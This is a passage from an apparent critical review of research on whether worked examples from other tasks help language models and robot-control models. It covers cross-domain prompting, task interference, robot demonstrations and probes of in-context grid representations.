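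For the 27B model, the choice matters less. With ProofWriter examples chosen by embedding retrieval, it scored 87.3%, 87.7%, 90.0% and 89.0% as the number of examples rose from one to four. A cautious estimate compares the one-example score with the higher baseline of about 83%, which gives a gain of about four points, or 13 puzzles, instead of twelve points. Against the lower baseline, the one-example gain is nearly ten points. The examples probably helped this model, but the published scores don't show by how much.

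### The subject of the examples hardly matters

ProofWriter examples brought the 27B model's score on LogicalDeduction, a set of ordering puzzles, to 90.0%, while examples from LogicalDeduction itself brought it to at most 89.7%, with embedding retrieval. If the model were learning from the prompt how to solve ordering puzzles, the LogicalDeduction examples should have helped most.

*CoDA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same team, also took examples from CommonsenseQA, as Kojima and colleagues had. With embedding retrieval, these examples raised the 27B model's LogicalDeduction score from 77.7% to 86.2%. School arithmetic raised it to 86.5%, ProofWriter to 87.3% and FOLIO to 82.7%. CommonsenseQA's questions about everyday life contain little that would help anyone put objects in order, yet they worked about as well as the logic problems.

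This is fairly good evidence that the model could already solve the extra puzzles and that the examples acted as a cue, but a cue other than an example might also work. Liu and colleagues used one fixed wording for each benchmark's instruction, and it told the model to think step by step "concisely". A model that follows this too literally might leave out steps it needs, and any worked solution might counteract that by showing how much detail is acceptable. Two easy tests would be to delete the word "concisely" and to tell the model to write down the complete order before choosing an option. If either change produced the same gain, the strict claim would be false for these puzzles.

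### Is there a size threshold?

Liu and colleagues propose an "example absorption threshold", a model size above which examples from other tasks reliably help and below which they often do harm. The Gemma results fit this idea. The 4B model often lost points, the 12B model had mixed results, and the 27B model mostly gained.

The statistical evidence across all the models is much weaker. For each model and pairing, the researchers calculated whether the score tended to rise as they added examples. This tendency had a correlation of 0.21 with model size, which means that size is associated with about 4% of the variation. The correlation is statistically significant, but it doesn't establish a threshold, which would appear as a jump at a particular size. Twelve models from different families are too few to locate one. The measure also compares only larger and smaller numbers of examples, so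 it doesn't show whether the examples improved on the zero-shot prompt.

The number of answer options predicted the benefit from additional examples better than size did. Liu and colleagues multiplied the number of options in the source task by the number in the target task and found a rank correlation of −0.39 between this product and the benefit, so more options went with less benefit. They interpret the product as a measure of task complexity, but the result could also arise from models confusing the two tasks' sets of answers.

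Qwen3 32B, one of the largest models, is the clearest exception to the threshold. It scored 88.7% on LogicalDeduction without examples, 77.0% with one arithmetic example and 65.0% with four. Qwen3 14B, less than half the size, stayed at about 98% or higher with the same kind of examples. The larger model's difficulty was with arithmetic examples rather than examples in general, since two solved puzzles from LogicalDeduction raised its score from 86.0% to 96.0%.

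Even Gemma 3 27B sometimes did worse with more examples. Its score on LogicalDeduction fell from 86.0% with one FOLIO example to 80.7% with four.

### Did the examples repair the reasoning?

To find out why the examples helped, Liu and colleagues collected the LogicalDeduction puzzles that Gemma 3 27B had answered wrongly zero-shot but correctly with examples. They used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to sort these puzzles and the retrieved examples into four groups by the structure of the reasoning they require. In a chain, each conclusion leads to the next. In a branching structure, separate lines of reasoning have to be combined. In a blocking structure, some condition prevents a conclusion that would otherwise follow. The fourth group held everything else.

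For puzzles with a chain structure, the reported "repair ratio" was 52.6% to 65.8% with embedding retrieval but 18.4% to 26.3% with BM25. The researchers conclude that an example helps when its reasoning structure is compatible with the puzzle's, because the model can then restore the step it left out.

The analysis can't support this conclusion, because it leaves out the puzzles that the model solved without examples but got wrong with them. The 27B model solved 233 of the 300 puzzles without examples and 270 with the best set of ProofWriter examples. It may have gained 37 correct answers and lost none, or gained 60 and lost 23. In the second case, much of the "repair" could be answers changing more or less at random. Paired statistical tests use both counts for this reason.

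Some puzzles would count as repaired even if the prompt contained no example. In the zero-shot runs that accompanied the BM25 experiments, the same model solved at least 248 puzzles. Applying the repair analysis to the two zero-shot runs would therefore find at least 15 puzzles that went from wrong to right, which could also be sorted by structure. Separating real repairs from chance would require running each puzzle many times with and without the example.

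They would also need to know how common each structure is among the puzzles the model still got wrong. Both retrieval methods return mostly chain-like examples for any puzzle, so it is unsurprising that many repaired puzzles had one in the prompt. The groups also seem small, since every repair ratio Liu and colleagues quote in their text corresponds to a whole number out of 38.

The difference between the retrieval methods largely disappears across all the models and pairings that the researchers tested statistically. Prompts averaged 66.6% with embedding retrieval and 66.7% with BM25, which is well within chance. If embedding retrieval were much better at finding examples with the right structure, and structure were what mattered, its average should be higher. A more direct test would pair the same puzzle with a chain-like example in one run and a branching example in another, keeping length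 and answer format constant.

### Choosing examples by their neurons

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval*, tried to find examples with matching structure by using the model's own activations. They looked for "domain-invariant neurons", meaning positions in the model's activations that behave similarly for arithmetic and for logic. The method has five steps:

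1. Feed the model questions from the source and target tasks. For each question x, average the activation of each neuron k over all the words, which gives h̄ₖ(x).
2. Pool the questions from both tasks and calculate the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of these averages.
3. Calculate a z-score for each task, which states how far the neuron's mean for that task lies from the pooled mean, in standard deviations: zₖ = (task mean − μₖ) / σₖ.
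4. Keep the neuron if both z-scores are above a threshold τ or both are below −τ. If too many neurons qualify, keep those with the largest scores.
5. Describe every question by the activations of the selected neurons alone, and put the two source examples most similar to the target question in the prompt, with some allowance for variety.

Step 4 cannot work as published, because the pooled mean always lies between the two task means. If a neuron averages 2 on arithmetic and 4 on logic, and each task has the same number of questions, the pooled mean is 3, so the neuron's z-score is negative for arithmetic and positive for logic. Every neuron has one negative and one positive score unless its two task means are equal, in which case both scores are zero. No neuron can pass a positive threshold on both tasks. The researchers' program must have used some other rule, perhaps one that compares each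 neuron with the other neurons in its layer, and it is unclear what the selected neurons have in common.

To show that the neurons matter, Yan and colleagues removed them from Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time, and measured the increase in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. In the sixth layer from the end, perplexity rose by 7.99%. Removing equally many random neurons raised it by 0.07% on average over 300 trials. The p-value was 0.033, however, so roughly ten of the 300 random sets did at least as much damage. A few very influential neurons may cause most of the effect. The test shows that the selected neurons help the model predict text, but not that they transfer reasoning from one subject to another. A better test would use random neurons with equally strong activations as the control and measure accuracy on the reasoning questions.

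Comparing retrieval using selected neurons with retrieval using random neurons is more informative. Both kinds of prompt contained two arithmetic examples from GSM8K, and the target was FOLIO.

| Model | No examples | Examples chosen with random neurons | Examples chosen with selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.8% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
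| Qwen3 8B | 81.7% | 84.0% | 85.5% |

Random neurons produced most of the gain for Llama (4.0 of 6.4 points) and for Qwen3 8B, but not for the two Qwen2.5 models. The selected neurons did better than random ones in all four models, and Yan and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. But even random neurons pick out examples that resemble the target question in some way, so the experiment doesn't show how well the models would have done with two randomly chosen arithmetic problems.

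Llama's 7.0-point gain on FOLIO in the main results is the largest in the study. Across nine models and four pairings, examples chosen using selected neurons raised scores by only about 0.9 points on average compared with no examples, and nearly three quarters of that gain came from FOLIO. The paper's headline improvement of 1.8% is relative to other ways of preparing examples, which on average did worse than no examples. The scores printed for the two rival methods are identical in every cell, so one set is presumably a copying error.

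The baseline is again a problem because it varies between papers. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.3% on FOLIO in this study and 59.3% in Liu and colleagues' study. In *CoDA*, Yan and colleagues report zero-shot scores of 68.5% for one pairing and 70.2% for another. The test sets or settings may have differed, but all three papers come from the same team and name the same model. Llama's 63% with specially chosen examples is lower than either of its zero-shot scores in *CoDA*, the later paper, so it would be hard to argue that the examples revealed an ability the model couldn't show without them.

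### Two repaired answers

The neuron study also includes some complete answers, so readers can check what an example changed. One FOLIO question states that The Legend of Zelda sold more than a million copies and that any game with such sales is on the Top 10 list. The model has to judge the statement that Zelda is not on the list. Without examples, it correctly worked out that the game should be on the list, but then treated the statement as another given fact and called it true. With an arithmetic problem about bearded Scrabble champions in the prompt, it again concluded that the game should be on the list, and correctly called the statement false.

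The answer improved, but the example doesn't address the original mistake. The first answer mixed up the claim to be judged with the facts the model could rely on, and did not leave out a step of the deduction. The Scrabble problem is about multiplying percentages. A second run without the example might also have produced the right answer, since the researchers sampled answers with some randomness, at a temperature of 0.6.

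In another case, the question is about Bonnie, who may or may not chaperone school dances. Given an arithmetic problem about pupils learning from home as an example, the model changed its answer to "false", which the researchers count as correct. But its new reasoning treats two of its earlier steps as contradictory, although both can be true. One step is that Bonnie is not a student if she chaperones dances, and the other is that she is a student if she is engaged with school events. With three possible answers, a model will sometimes get the right one by luck despite faulty reasoning. *CoDA* uses the same facts about Bonnie, with a different question, to illustrate how examples from another subject can mislead a model.

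### Text examples compared with a trained adapter

By the time of *CoDA*, the team had become more sceptical of its earlier approach. Yan and colleagues describe the gains from cross-domain examples as modest and argue that models struggle to transfer reasoning between subjects when given only text. In their own tests with embedding retrieval, the examples raised scores by an average of only about 1.2 points across eight models and eight pairings.

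CoDA therefore replaces the examples with an adapter, a small trained network that adjusts the model's activations at a middle layer. The adapter A changes the original activation h to z = h + A(h). For source questions, training aims to make z resemble the activations the model produces when given the question together with its worked solution. It also aims to make the adjusted activations for source and target questions hard to tell apart. Training uses the target questions but not their answers.

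The table shows average scores for the three Gemma models over the eight pairings.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 61.5% | 73.0% | 76.0% |
| Examples chosen by BM25 | 51.7% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| Examples chosen by embedding | 58.5% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| Examples chosen by ConE | 60.0% | 78.4% | 82.4% |
| Examples chosen by selected neurons | 66.4% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
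| Trained adapter | 67.9% | 81.3% | 85.0% |

(The first row is calculated from the individual scores. The averages printed in the paper for the two larger models are 73.6% and 77.2%, which don't match them.)

The adapter scored higher than text examples chosen with selected neurons, but by no more than 1.5 points. Text therefore did nearly as well as direct changes to the activations for these models, which weakens the argument that text is the bottleneck. Half of the eight pairings also use LogicalDeduction as the target, and examples from almost any subject had already helped the 27B model on that benchmark.

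The 4B model's results are a further problem for the absorption threshold. It scored 60.7% on LogicalDeduction without examples. With arithmetic examples, it scored 42.3% when they were chosen using BM25, 56.3% using embedding retrieval and 72.0% using selected neurons. This small model lost 18 points or gained 11 depending on which arithmetic problems were in the prompt, so its size alone can't have determined whether it could use them.

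## Experiments in which examples from other tasks do nothing or do harm

Examples from another subject often lowered the scores of the smaller models that Liu and colleagues tested. Other researchers have found losses in larger models, in conversations and in robots, and some have found that even examples of the target task make no difference. The size of a loss depends on what researchers compare the score with. A score lower than the model gets with no examples means that the examples did harm, but a score lower than it gets with examples of the target task may only mean that those examples are more useful.

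### A scoring error in arithmetic tests

*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tests whether worked solutions still help newer models with mathematics. It uses GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH, a harder set. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

When scoring GSM8K, common evaluation programs ignored the box and took the last number in the reply as the answer. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem, boxes the correct answer of 18, and then adds that the baker made 48 rolls and sold 30. The program records 30 and marks the reply wrong. Solved examples that end with "So the answer is 18" make this error less likely, because a model that copies the ending puts its answer last.

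With this scoring, eight solved examples consistently beat the zero-shot prompt. When the researchers changed the program to read the number in the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the others. They had at first corrected only the zero-shot scores, which biased the comparison against the examples, but the conclusion mostly held once they corrected the rest.

They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" to see which parts mattered. They blanked out the questions first, then the solutions too, except for the words "So the answer is", and finally everything. Accuracy fell at each stage and ended at the zero-shot level. The closing phrase still helped without any arithmetic before it, so at least that part of the benefit was format recovery. These tests used the uncorrected program, so they can't show whether the worked steps also improved the reasoning.

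A fairer test used the corrected program for every prompt and took eight examples from the training questions of the same dataset. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing them, including at random, by similarity and by the complexity of the solution. With these examples, the stronger models usually did about as well as zero-shot, or worse. On GSM8K, two models did better with the complex solutions than zero-shot, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or two or three questions in a test of about 1,300. On MATH, nearly all the prompts with examples did worse than the zero-shot prompt.

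The examples may have been too simple for these models, so the researchers tried solutions written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These were generally better than the ordinary examples but only occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing as much as half of the examples' text with "XXX" made little difference in most settings. The researchers conclude that strong models largely ignore the examples and follow the instruction.

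The weaker models LLaMA-2 7B, Qwen 7B and LLaMA 3.2 1B did improve clearly with examples under the corrected scoring. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is newer and much smaller than the two 7B models, did best without examples. The researchers suggest that the weaker models lacked reasoning patterns that newer models acquire in training, and that the examples supplied the missing steps. If so, the models were learning from the prompt, but the results would look the same if they could already produce those steps and only needed a cue.

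All these examples were solved mathematics problems, like the questions, so the study doesn't directly test examples from other tasks. But it casts doubt on any GSM8K gain measured by taking the last number in the reply. It also suggests that a strong model, once told to work step by step, has little hidden ability at school arithmetic left for an example to reveal. That fits the result for Gemma 3 27B, whose GSM8K score hardly changed when its prompt contained logic problems.

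Examples from other tasks can help even where the target task's own examples don't. On Financial-Phrasebank, a film review helped the small LLaMA-2 model when a solved example of the task itself did not. Models also have more room to improve on tasks they do badly zero-shot than on school arithmetic.

### Changing the subject in a conversation

A chat model's prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, so a user who asks for several news summaries and then poses an algebra problem has given the model examples from another task. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, measured how this affects accuracy. They wrote conversations with six turns of one task, all answered correctly, followed by a question from another. They compared the model's accuracy on these questions with its zero-shot accuracy.

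The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions about abstract algebra. The figures are relative changes, so a fall from 40% to 36% counts as −10%.

| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract algebra | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| News summaries | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |
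| Film reviews rated positive or negative | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |

Ten of the twelve changes of task lowered accuracy, but the individual figures are imprecise because the algebra test has only 100 questions. For a model that solves 30 of them zero-shot, a 10% loss is three questions. GPT-3.5's loss after the news summaries has a reported spread of 11.3 points either way, so it could easily be noise. The three losses for GPT-4 are not independent evidence, because they are all measured from the same zero-shot score.

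Mistral's 12.2% gain after film reviews is weak evidence of a revealed ability, even though film reviews contain no algebra. If the model started with 30 correct answers, the gain would be fewer than four more. It is also the only sizeable gain among twelve results, and the same model lost 22.6% after news summaries.

When the final question asked for the sentiment of a film review, changing the task made little difference. Accuracy fell in seven cases and rose in five, with changes ranging from −5.3% to +2.7%.

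Gupta and colleagues also wanted a measure that works without knowing the right answers. They call it task-switch sensitivity:

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ]

Here u is the final question, h is the earlier conversation, and r\* is the model's most likely reply given only the question. If the conversation makes that reply less likely, τ is positive. For Llama 2 on the algebra questions, τ was 9.9 after film reviews and 31.5 after other algebra questions, although the other algebra questions changed its accuracy by only 1.4%. The measure therefore seems to depend on the wording of a reply as well as the answer. A model that switches from a full sentence to a single letter can have a high τ while choosing the same option.

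The harm was also hard to predict. It did not correlate with the length of the earlier answers, and it correlated only weakly with how different the two tasks were, as ranked by other language models. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model as well as the pair of tasks.

### Which differences matter

*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) investigated what causes the losses, using models that accept both text and images. The three text tasks were judging film reviews, solving multiple-choice mathematics questions and answering questions about tweets. The three image tasks were answering simple questions about pictures (VQAv2), answering questions that need outside knowledge (OK-VQA) and writing captions. The experiments covered all 30 ordered pairs of different tasks, with one, three or five solved examples before each question.

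Switching from text to images caused much larger losses than switching from images to text. The table shows the average relative change with three examples.

| Model | Text examples before an image question | Image examples before a text question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −30.4% | −2.9% |
| Gemma 3n | −39.9% | −5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | −29.4% | +0.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | −16.1% | −1.0% |

The baseline here is different from Gupta and colleagues'. Kawarada and colleagues compared each score with the score after examples of the target task:

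change = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

They did this to keep the length of the conversation constant, but as a result, a negative figure does not necessarily mean that examples from another task did harm. Suppose a model scores 40% with no examples, 50% with examples from another task and 80% with examples of the target task. The formula gives (50 − 80)/80 = −37.5%, even though the examples from the other task helped.

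This matters most for the worst result, in which GPT-4.1-mini scored 62.6% lower on VQAv2 after three mathematics questions than after three VQAv2 questions. VQAv2 requires a very short answer, which the scorer compares with answers that people gave. VQAv2 examples show the model how short the answer should be, but mathematics examples don't. When VQAv2 examples preceded mathematics questions, the loss was only 4.8%. A multiple-choice question already lists the possible answers, so the model needs less help with the format. All three image tasks require free text in a particular style, while two of the three text tasks have fixed options, so answer format may partly explain the difference between text and images.

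The researchers tried to separate these factors by sorting the pairs by whether the answer format changed. With three examples, GPT-4.1-mini lost 15.4% on average when the format changed and 9.3% when it stayed the same, while the other three models showed no significant difference. But only four of the 30 pairs kept the same format, so the comparison is based on very few tasks.

A change in the reasoning requirement did no significant additional harm. But each task had only a yes-or-no label for whether it needed reasoning, and mathematics and OK-VQA were both labelled "yes", even though solving an equation and knowing a fact about an object in a picture require very different steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a solved arithmetic problem would help or hinder a model that has to put runners in order.

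### Robots controlled by a language model

Robot experiments include some of the largest effects in both directions. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulations in Cross-task Generalization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a text-only language model to control a simulated robot arm. They had 200 demonstrations of each of 18 tasks and tested the model on 23 other tasks. Thirteen of the new tasks shared some objects or movements with the original 18, and ten shared neither.

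The researchers first turned each demonstration into text. They wrote each object's position as coordinates on a grid with 100 steps in each direction, as in "block: [52, 50, 19]", and each action as a list of seven numbers, such as [53, 57, 17, 0, 36, 53, 0]. The first three numbers are the gripper's target position, the next three are its rotation in steps of five degrees, and the last sets whether it should be open or closed. The prompt contained 18 demonstrations from the old tasks, then the new instruction and the positions of the objects. The model had to write the list of actions.

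The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 succeeded in 23.5% of attempts, and the 72-billion-parameter version in 30.1%. The best specialized robot model tested succeeded in 17.5%, even after training on the 18 old tasks. The larger Qwen model removed a USB stick from a computer in 98.7% of attempts and turned off a lamp in 86.7%, but it put an umbrella away in only 1.3%.

Zhang, Wu and Han (2026), in *Decompose and Recompose*, used the same 23 tasks and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They added a short label to each demonstrated action, such as "Grasp[knife]", and also tested the model with no demonstrations.

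| Demonstrations from other tasks | Success on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 5 | 19.8% |
| 10 | 23.7% |
| 15 | 24.9% |
| 20 | 26.4% |

(The separate averages for easier and harder tasks imply 21.1% with five demonstrations, so the printed 19.8% may be an error.)

Part of the rise from zero to 26.4% using only examples from other tasks came from teaching the model the action format, rather than from eliciting a hidden ability. Without demonstrations, the model produced no valid action sequences, and it had no good way to know what the numbers meant. In Zhang and colleagues' system, for instance, a rotation of 0 degrees is written as 36, because the count starts at −180 degrees and goes up in steps of five. A model could not guess this, however good it was at planning movements.

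The choice of demonstrations mattered much less than having some. With randomly chosen demonstrations and no skill labels, Zhang and colleagues' model still succeeded in 21.6% of attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, random selection lowered the larger model's success rate from 30.1% to 25.2%. One would expect this if much of the benefit came from the action format, which is the same in every demonstration. All the demonstrations also show useful habits, such as moving to an object before closing the gripper.

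Format can't fully explain the models' success, though. A model also has to work out where to move in a scene it hasn't seen before, and the larger Qwen model did this better with the same kind of prompt. The models probably had some of that skill already. But success kept rising with more demonstrations, up to 20 in one study and about 12 in the other. If the model needed only the format, a few should have been enough. The additional ones may have taught it movements it could reuse.

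A better zero-shot test would explain the seven numbers fully, including the direction of each axis and the codes for the gripper, without showing a solved task. If the model then succeeded about as often as it does with demonstrations, the lack of a full explanation would account for the original score of zero. If it still failed, demonstrations in the correct format but with random movements would show whether it also needs to see correct movements.

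### A robot given the wrong task's demonstrations

In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model that controls a robot by turning camera images and instructions into movements. The model's developers had trained it further on 12 tasks, with frames from demonstrations in its input, so that it would learn to use them. At each step, the system searches 20 demonstrations for the four frames that look most like the current camera image and gives the model those frames, along with the action the demonstrator took in each.

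Li and colleagues replaced each task's demonstrations with those of another task. The robot's success rate fell from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks that were not in the model's additional training, and from 87.9% to 1.7% on the 12 tasks that the model had practised. The researchers ran each attempt twice from the same starting position, once with each set of demonstrations. In 248 of the 400 pairs, the robot succeeded only with the right demonstrations, and there were no pairs in which it succeeded only with the wrong ones.

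The model could hardly do the practised tasks with the wrong frames in its input, even though it had trained on those tasks. In training, the frames presumably came from the right task, so copying the demonstrated actions worked well, and the model apparently learned to depend on them. Its failure with the wrong demonstrations therefore shows how strongly it follows what it is given, but is little evidence of what else it could do.

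The models needed different things from the demonstrations, so these results are consistent with the success of the text-controlled robots. Qwen2.5 had no training in the robot's action format, and demonstrations of any task could show it that format. The model in Li and colleagues' study could already use its action format and relied on the demonstrations to choose its next action, so a frame from another task leads it toward the wrong movement. The comparisons also differ, as the table shows. A dash means the comparison did not include that condition.

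| Study and tasks | No demonstrations | Another task's demonstrations | The task's own demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, new tasks | 0.0% | 26.4% | – |
| Li and colleagues, held-out tasks | – | 0.6% | 26.2% |
| Li and colleagues, practised tasks | – | 1.7% | 87.9% |

Without a score for no demonstrations, we can't tell whether the wrong demonstrations made Li and colleagues' robot worse or merely failed to help. The result also comes from a single version of the model. Three other published versions did no better with the right demonstrations than with the wrong ones, but they succeeded in at most 4 of 40 attempts, so they may have been unable to do the tasks. Even in the main version, five of the eight held-out tasks had a success rate of zero with their own demonstrations, so the whole fall from 26.2% comes from the other three.

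In the study's main experiment, choosing examples by similarity, as Liu and colleagues did with text, worked about as well as choosing them at random. Li and colleagues gave the robot five of a task's own 20 demonstrations. It succeeded in 55.7% of attempts with the demonstrations that looked most like the current scene, 55.5% with randomly chosen ones, and 66.4% with ones that had worked well in earlier trials.

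Choosing demonstrations by similarity could even bring in ones from the wrong task. Two of the tasks took place in the same scene but had different goals. When the researchers mixed the demonstrations for these two tasks, about half of the five most similar ones belonged to the wrong task. Success fell from 70.0% to 52.5% on one task and from 47.5% to 35.0% on the other, although with 40 attempts each, these are drops of only seven and five successes.

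### Following the wrong rule

*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on images with the right demonstrations, with the wrong ones and with none. The demonstrations are pictures with answers, and the model has to work out the rule that connects each picture to its answer and apply it to a new picture. For example, each picture might contain a blue number and a red number, with their sum as the answer. The instruction only tells the model to look at the demonstrations and answer the final question.

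Qwen3-VL 8B often failed to find the rule. On two of the tasks it scored 44.8% with the general instruction and 78.3% when the instruction described the task. It scored nearly 100% when it first turned the pictures into text. It could therefore recognize what the pictures showed and infer the rule, but it didn't combine these abilities when the demonstrations were pictures. This is a clearer case of a hidden ability than most of the cross-domain results, and the model needed no example from another task to show it.

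The researchers then trained the model on 23,578 sets of pictures whose rules appeared only in the demonstrations. In a second version, they also hid some of the answers in the demonstrations to make the model attend more to the pictures. The table shows accuracy on five tasks with two demonstrations, calculated from the published changes.

| Demonstrations | Original model | After training | After training with hidden answers |
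|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57.5% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| Answers shuffled among the pictures | 38.2% | 38.8% | 43.2% |
| None | 32.2% | 25.8% | 30.2% |
| From a different rule | 14.0% | 10.7% | 6.4% |

All three models scored lower with demonstrations of a different rule than with no demonstrations. With shuffled answers, they scored much higher than with a different rule, and slightly higher than with no demonstrations. Shuffled answers show what an answer looks like without pointing to a consistent rule, so the much lower scores with a different rule suggest that the models found that rule and applied it. Part of the loss could also come from copying the other task's set of possible answers, as the LLaMA-2 models did in Chatterjee and colleagues' experiments.

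Training made the models better at using correct demonstrations and increased the drop in score when these were replaced with demonstrations of a different rule. The drop grew from 43.5 points to 63.8 after ordinary training, and to 71.4 after training with hidden answers. Compared with no demonstrations, however, ordinary training did not increase the harm, since the wrong rule lowered the original model's score by 18.2 points and the trained model's by 15.1. Only training with hidden answers increased this loss, to 23.8 points. The pattern was much the same with four demonstrations.

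Whether these answers count as mistakes is debatable. The instruction in Shabtay and colleagues' test didn't state the rule, so the demonstrations were the model's only evidence of what to do. If they all multiply the blue and red numbers, multiplying the next pair is a reasonable response, even if only the sum is scored as correct. The trained model could therefore score 10.7% and still be able to apply the expected rule, as it did in 74.5% of cases when the demonstrations showed that rule.

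## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can't tell from a low score whether a model lacked the information it needed or had it and didn't use it, so they sometimes examine the model's activations as well. Matsutani and colleagues did this in the grid experiment, measuring what a model had worked out from its prompt separately from what it answered. Their results support the idea that demonstrations can help a model use information it already has, but part of the gain in accuracy has a simpler cause.

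### A hidden grid of fruit

*ICLR* (2025), whose title is short for "In-Context Learning of Representations", introduced the basic set-up. The researchers assign a word to each point of a hidden grid, move at random from one point to a neighbouring one, and write down the words they pass. The model sees only this list of words. In Matsutani and colleagues' version the words are fruits, and a small grid might look like this:

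| apple | lime | fig | pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| grape | mango | plum | date |
| lemon | banana | olive | cherry |

A random walk could begin with apple, lime, mango, grape, lemon, banana, olive, plum, fig, pear, date, cherry. Fruits that follow each other in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so a long enough walk reveals the layout, except for which side is the right, because the same walk also fits the grid's mirror image. The prompt therefore gives example pairs for the rule "two steps to the right": apple → fig, lime → pear, grape → plum, lemon → olive. It ends with "mango →", and the correct answer is "date".

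Counting along the list doesn't help, because mango and date never appear two places apart. Matsutani and colleagues left out any question a model could solve by counting this way.

As the walk gets longer, the model's activations come to mirror the grid, so that neighbouring fruits have similar activations. jackransome replicated this finding in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* The finding means the model has something like a map of the grid, but it doesn't show that the model can use the map to answer questions.

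### Models that have the map and still fail

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* tested this with four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 13B). In the simplest test, the model only had to continue the walk with any neighbour of the last word. The models did this reliably when the walk was in their own unfinished reply and they could continue it directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new reply. The activations mirrored the grid about equally well in both cases. The researchers call such a map "inert", meaning that they can read it from the activations but it has no causal effect on the response.

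However, the model may not need a map to continue a walk. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* suggests that it could follow a simpler rule. If "mango" followed "lime" earlier in the list, the model predicts "mango" the next time "lime" appears. Words next to each other in the list are also neighbours on the grid, so this always gives a valid step. Attention heads are parts of the model that copy information from one position to another, and switching off the ones that carry out this rule made performance much worse. The failure after a delay could therefore be a failure to copy rather than to use a map.

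The two-step rule is a better test because copying the next word gives a neighbour, which is the wrong answer. All four models did poorly, with a best result of about 40% on a four-by-four grid. To check whether the models had failed to work out the rule from the pairs, the researchers also wrote each word's coordinates into the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. Those models could evidently infer and apply the rule when the prompt included the layout.

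The researchers also compared activations for the same word in two places. The model's map was fairly good where the word appeared in the walk, but fainter where it appeared in the pairs, which is where the model needed to apply the rule.

Letting models reason at length before answering only partly solved the problem. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models received walks of 1,500 words. Some did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored nearly perfectly when the prompt contained the coordinates. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the pairs linked one position to another, improved accuracy but did not make it perfect. These models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

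### Solved rounds from other grids

Matsutani and colleagues put complete rounds before the question, each with its own walk, pairs and solved question. The fruits were also in different places in each round, so a model could not answer by looking up where a fruit had been in an earlier round.

The experiment used five layouts: square grids with 16 and 25 points, a three-by-five rectangle, a triangular grid, and a grid whose opposite edges connect. Each layout was tested on 300 questions with between 0 and 32 solved rounds. All nine models improved with more rounds, though the gains levelled off. The models included Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 4 12B, Ministral 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3.

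Format recovery can't explain the gains in these open models, because the researchers scored them by forced choice among the fruits on the grid.

The rounds also helped when none of them used the layout in the question. For example, a model might see rounds on triangular and rectangular grids and then answer a question about a square one. It could not have taken the layout from the rounds, because both the shape and the positions of the fruits were different.

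Each round poses the same task as the question, even when the layout differs, like a puzzle about a different race given before the runners puzzle. A round could therefore teach the model the procedure, so the experiment doesn't test whether an unrelated demonstration could lead the model to use information it hadn't been using.

It also doesn't show exactly why the earlier attempt with solved rounds failed. That attempt kept each word in the same place in every round, but it also used different models and longer walks, with 500 words rather than the 48 to 80 in Matsutani and colleagues' walks. Changing only the placement of the words would show how much it matters.

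### Reading the map with a probe

To measure the map, Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether two fruits are neighbours. It works in three steps:

1. For each fruit, average its activations over every place where it appears in the final walk. This gives a vector h of several thousand numbers.
2. Reduce h to a point z in a plane by multiplying it by a matrix W, which the probe learns from 500 prompts. (The grid with joined edges needs four dimensions instead of two.)
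3. Estimate the probability that fruits u and v are neighbours from the distance between their points:

p(u, v) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The probe also learns the number β, which sets how close two points must be to count as neighbours. If β is 2 and the squared distance is 1, the probability is σ(1), or about 73%. At a squared distance of 4, it is σ(−2), or about 12%. If the activations contain the layout, the probe can place the fruits so that neighbours are close together.

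The researchers scored the probe with the AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen pair of neighbours than to a randomly chosen pair of non-neighbours. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, on the square grid of 16 points. Each figure is an average over five repetitions.

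| Layer | No solved rounds | 16 solved rounds | Probe trained with no rounds, tested with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
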